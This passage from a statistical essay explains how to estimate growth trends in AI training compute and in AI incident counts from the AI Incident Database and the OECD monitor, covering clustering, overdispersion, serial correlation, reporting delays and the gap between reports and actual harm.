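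Many developers don't disclose how much compute they use, so Epoch estimates it, for example from the number of chips, their speed, the length of the run and the share of the chips' capacity that was used. If it assumes too high a share for one undisclosed run, it probably does the same for others. These errors may also be concentrated in recent models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI companies became less transparent in 2025, with major gaps in what they disclose about compute.

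Suppose releases are spread evenly from 2020 to late 2026, and every training compute estimate in the second half of the period is twice the true value. A measured growth rate of 5 times a year would then correspond to a true rate of about 4.3 times a year. (This calculation and those below are new unless attributed to a source.) Resampling the models would not reveal the error, and adding more models estimated in the same way would not reduce it.

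Missing data can also make growth estimates inconsistent. Epoch AI broke compute growth into faster chips, more chips and longer training runs, which grew by factors of 1.41, 1.69 and 1.53 a year. Their product is 3.6, but the direct estimate of compute growth was 4.2. Epoch attributes the gap to different models lacking data for each factor. Among models with data for all three, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year.

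### Clustering by developer or by year

Clustered standard errors, tried earlier on the thirteen record-setting releases, allow any pattern of correlation within a group of models but none between groups. Clustering by developer suits compute data because a company's budget and chip supply affect several of its models. A developer whose runs are always twice the trend's size mostly raises the line if it is active throughout the period. If it enters late, it tilts the line. Clustering by year instead allows for conditions that all developers share, such as a new generation of chips. Models released in the same year have nearly the same date, so their shared errors hardly cancel. With $m$ models a year and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the slope's variance is larger than under independence by a factor of about

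$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With ten models a year and a correlation of only 0.2 within each year, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the standard error 1.7 times as large. This calculation still treats consecutive years as independent, although a chip shortage can easily last longer than a year.

A common rule of thumb is to have about 40 clusters. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the period from 2020 to 2026 covers seven years. With so few clusters, the variance estimate is usually too low and very noisy, especially if one developer accounts for much of the data. Some analysts cluster by both developer and year, but that requires many of each.

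The wild cluster bootstrap, which Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller proposed in 2008, is a popular remedy. It creates artificial data sets by randomly choosing, for each cluster, whether to flip the signs of all its residuals. With three clusters, there are only eight combinations of signs, and each has a mirror image that gives an equally large test statistic. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/8, or 25%, so the method can't produce a 95% interval. A p-value below 5% requires at least six clusters.

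A method from Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller works with fewer clusters. It estimates a separate slope for each cluster and treats those slopes as the data. Epoch estimated that training compute for the top models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta grew by factors of 5.3, 4.9 and 7.1 a year. Averaging the logarithms of these rates gives a factor of 5.7. With two degrees of freedom, the 90% interval is 4.1 to 7.9, over four times as wide on a log scale as Epoch's interval of 4.9 to 5.7 for all frontier models. The comparison is rough because the three series start in different years and because this method estimates growth for a typical developer, not for the frontier. The method also assumes that the three companies' errors are independent, which is doubtful because they buy similar chips and watch one another's spending.

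### Two counts of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether it qualifies. According to Stanford HAI, the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Its editors group reports about the same event, so *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) counted 4,743 reports but only 962 incidents. Yearly totals change as editors add older cases, and Voice&Data reported an earlier count of 346 for 2025.

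The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an automated system run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), records far more incidents. It recorded 435 in January 2026, the highest monthly total up to then, and averaged 326 a month over the six months ending that month. By early October 2026, its running total was about 18,100, including hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet.

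The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor counts incidents and hazards. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. Another model compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and merges those that match. Articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry.

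### Trend regression for counts

Monthly counts are evenly spaced, and the OECD's series has about 70 of them, so they are much closer than model releases to the data Newey-West was designed for. The usual trend model is a Poisson regression,

$$\log\mu_t=a+bt,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the expected count in month $t$ and $e^{12b}$ is the factor by which it grows in a year. In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. Real incident counts are usually overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than this, because one event or research project can produce several entries at once.

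With a mean of 326 incidents a month, the Poisson standard deviation is 18. January's 435 is then six standard deviations above the average, which cannot be ordinary Poisson noise. Negative binomial regression adds a second term to the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_t)=\mu_t+\alpha\mu_t^2.$$

If the underlying monthly rate varies by 15% around its mean, $\alpha$ is 0.0225 and the standard deviation rises to 52. January's count is then only two standard deviations above the average, and some of the excess may also come from the upward trend.

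Negative binomial regression allows for overdispersion but still assumes that months are independent. A simple alternative is to fit the Poisson model and replace its standard error with a HAC one, which allows for both overdispersion and serial correlation. The fitted growth rate remains valid in large samples if the equation for the mean is right, even when the counts aren't Poisson. The HAC calculation is the same as for a fitted line, where the residual is now the month's actual count minus its expected count.

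The correction is much more accurate with more months of data. For a straight line through 60 monthly values with equal variance, the Newey-West variance with three lags averages 83% of the true value if months are independent. With two lags on the thirteen model releases, it averaged 52%. If successive months have a correlation of 0.5, the figure for 60 months falls to about 54%, and a nominal 95% Newey-West interval covers the true slope at most 85% of the time, compared with 75% for the naive interval.

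### When last month's count enters the model

A HAC correction doesn't describe how a busy month affects the next one. Scott Zeger proposed a model in 1988 that does this through an unobserved factor. The expected count is the trend multiplied by a random factor that averages 1 and changes slowly, such as the level of media interest. If the factor has variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho_k$ between months $k$ apart, then

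$$\mathrm{Var}(y_t)=\mu_t+\sigma^2\mu_t^2,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(y_t,y_{t-k})=\sigma^2\rho_k\,\mu_t\mu_{t-k}.$$

One factor therefore explains both overdispersion and serial correlation, and $b$ is still the growth rate.

In this model, small counts can also hide persistence. Suppose the factor has a variance of 0.02 and a month-to-month correlation of 0.8. For a database with 326 incidents a month, the correlation between successive counts would be 0.69. For one with 30 a month, about the AIID's rate in 2025, it would be only 0.30, because Poisson variation makes up a larger share of the variance when counts are small. A low correlation in a small database is therefore weak evidence that periods of high or low incident rates are short.

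Integer-valued GARCH models use past counts directly. René Ferland, Alain Latour and Driss Oraichi introduced the name in 2006, by analogy with a model of volatility in financial markets. The simplest version is

$$\lambda_t=\omega+\alpha y_{t-1}+\beta\lambda_{t-1},$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the count expected for month $t$ given the past, $y_{t-1}$ is last month's count and $\alpha$ is no longer the overdispersion parameter. With $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.4$, a month with 30 more incidents than expected raises the next month's forecast by 9. The effect then shrinks by 30% each month. If $\alpha+\beta$ reaches 1, shocks no longer fade.

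This model is more useful for forecasting than for measuring a trend. In the version for logarithms, the long-run growth rate is the trend coefficient divided by $1-\alpha-\beta$, so when $\alpha+\beta$ is near 1 it is as unstable as the long-run slope in a dynamic regression. The Poisson version also produces little overdispersion. With the values above, the variance is only 1.18 times the mean, whereas the OECD example needed a ratio of about 8. A negative binomial version would fit better.

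An editorial rule can also look like contagion between incidents in the model. If late articles about a June hack become new entries in July, the estimate of $\alpha$ will be positive even if the hack led to no further attacks.

### A year of new database entries

The AIID's quarterly reviews provide a short series that anyone can check. The numbers of new incident IDs come from the first and last ID in each batch:

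| Period | New incident IDs | Poisson trend |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 96 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 109 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 123 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 139 |

The fitted trend is growth of 13% a quarter, or 63% a year. The standard Poisson formula gives a 95% interval of 18% to 126% a year. The residuals vary more than a Poisson model predicts, by a factor of 1.2, but that factor is estimated from only two degrees of freedom. Adjusting for the extra variation and using the t multiplier for two degrees of freedom, 4.30, widens the interval to between a 26% fall and a 259% rise a year. Four observations are too few for a HAC correction or for adding a lagged count to the regression.

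The last batch also shows how much the trend depends on editorial work. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election prompted a deliberate search back through local coverage. Fifteen of the 148 new IDs concern Kosovo, and without them the estimated growth rate falls from 63% to 41% a year. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

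### Delays, duplicates and changing rules

Of the 148 incidents in that batch, 144 have dates. Only 56 of these happened between May and July 2026. Another 35 happened earlier in 2026, 41 in 2025 and 12 before that. The batch added 41 incidents to the 2025 count, equal to 11% of the total Stanford HAI had reported for that year.

A count of incidents by date of entry measures the editors' output. Counting by the date of the incident instead understates the latest months, because many of their incidents aren't in the database yet. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* tracks the delay between an incident and the first published report about it, but editors add the case only after a further delay.

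Incomplete counts for recent months can greatly distort a trend. Suppose incidents grow 3% a month, or 43% a year, for two years, but the counts for the last three months are only 80%, 60% and 40% complete. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the counts would show growth of just 18% a year. The standard error might rise slightly, but the confidence interval would still be centred on the wrong growth rate.

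Analysts can leave out the latest months or estimate what is missing. To estimate it, they save regular copies of the database and measure how complete a month's count usually is after one month, two months and so on. They then divide each recent count by its expected completeness to correct it. This works only if reporting delays stay stable, and a search like the one for Kosovo changes them.

Duplicate entries also distort incident counts, especially in an automated monitor. In early October 2026, the OECD's page had two entries about the same deepfake of an Indian actress and two about a leak of data on 146 loan agents at a South Korean lender. If duplicates are a constant share of entries, they raise the level of the series but not its growth rate. But if heavily covered events produce more duplicates, growing press interest will raise the count even when harm has not increased.

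The OECD has changed its inclusion rules too. Until November 2024, it used a classifier, described in the OECD's *Event Registry data*, that also counted deviations from an AI system's expected performance. The current definitions require actual or plausible harm. The OECD is reclassifying older events under the new method, which should make the series more consistent, but past counts can keep changing as a result.

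An analyst who knows when a rule changed can add a step to the regression at that date. This makes the slope estimate much less precise, because a step and a slope can look alike. If the change falls in the middle of an evenly spaced series, adding the step doubles the slope's standard error.

Changes in processing can be harder to identify. The OECD total was about 16,133 when the newest entry was from 29 June 2026. It reached about 17,048 on 16 September, by the OECD's count, and 18,100 by 4 October. The total therefore grew by about 12 entries a day over the summer and then by about 58 a day. A wave of AI-assisted hacking may explain some of this increase, as may a batch of older events, and the totals alone can't separate the two.

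### Reports and harm

The number of recorded incidents depends on how many harmful events happen, what share of them the press covers and what share of those the database includes:

$$R_t=H_t\,p_t\,q_t.$$

$R_t$ is the product of these quantities, so its growth rate on a log scale is the sum of theirs. A regression on $R_t$ estimates that sum, and no standard error can separate growth in harm from growth in coverage. The AIID's count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If the share of harmful events that reached the database had risen from 10% to 13% over that period, harm itself would have grown by only about 20%.

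The share has changed over the database's history. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute the low number of reports in 2022 to limits on data collection rather than a real decline. They also warn that the AIID can't be used to extrapolate the total number of incidents.

Dividing incident counts by the amount of AI news is a partial remedy. The OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. This makes it less likely that AI news is becoming more negative, but it doesn't show that AI is becoming safer. A surge of articles about new products would lower the share without preventing any harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares 14 themes in the same way, so a theme's share can fall while its number of incidents rises.

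Counts also give every entry the same weight. In the AIID's summer batch, the wrongful banning of more than 8,000 Discord users counts as one incident, and so does an AI-generated picture that won a photography prize. The OECD's total includes a speech by SoftBank's chief executive about the dangers of AI, which is classified as a hazard. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to rate the severity of AIID incidents, which helps with the weighting, but according to the repository, voluntary reporting still biases the sample.

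Estimating a trend in harm requires a fixed reporting rule and a measure of exposure, such as hours of use. Automated driving comes closer to meeting these requirements than most uses of AI. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and miles driven can serve as the measure of exposure. A Poisson regression can include the logarithm of miles driven with its coefficient fixed at 1, so that $b$ measures growth in crashes per mile. No comparable record exists for deepfake scams or harmful chatbot conversations.
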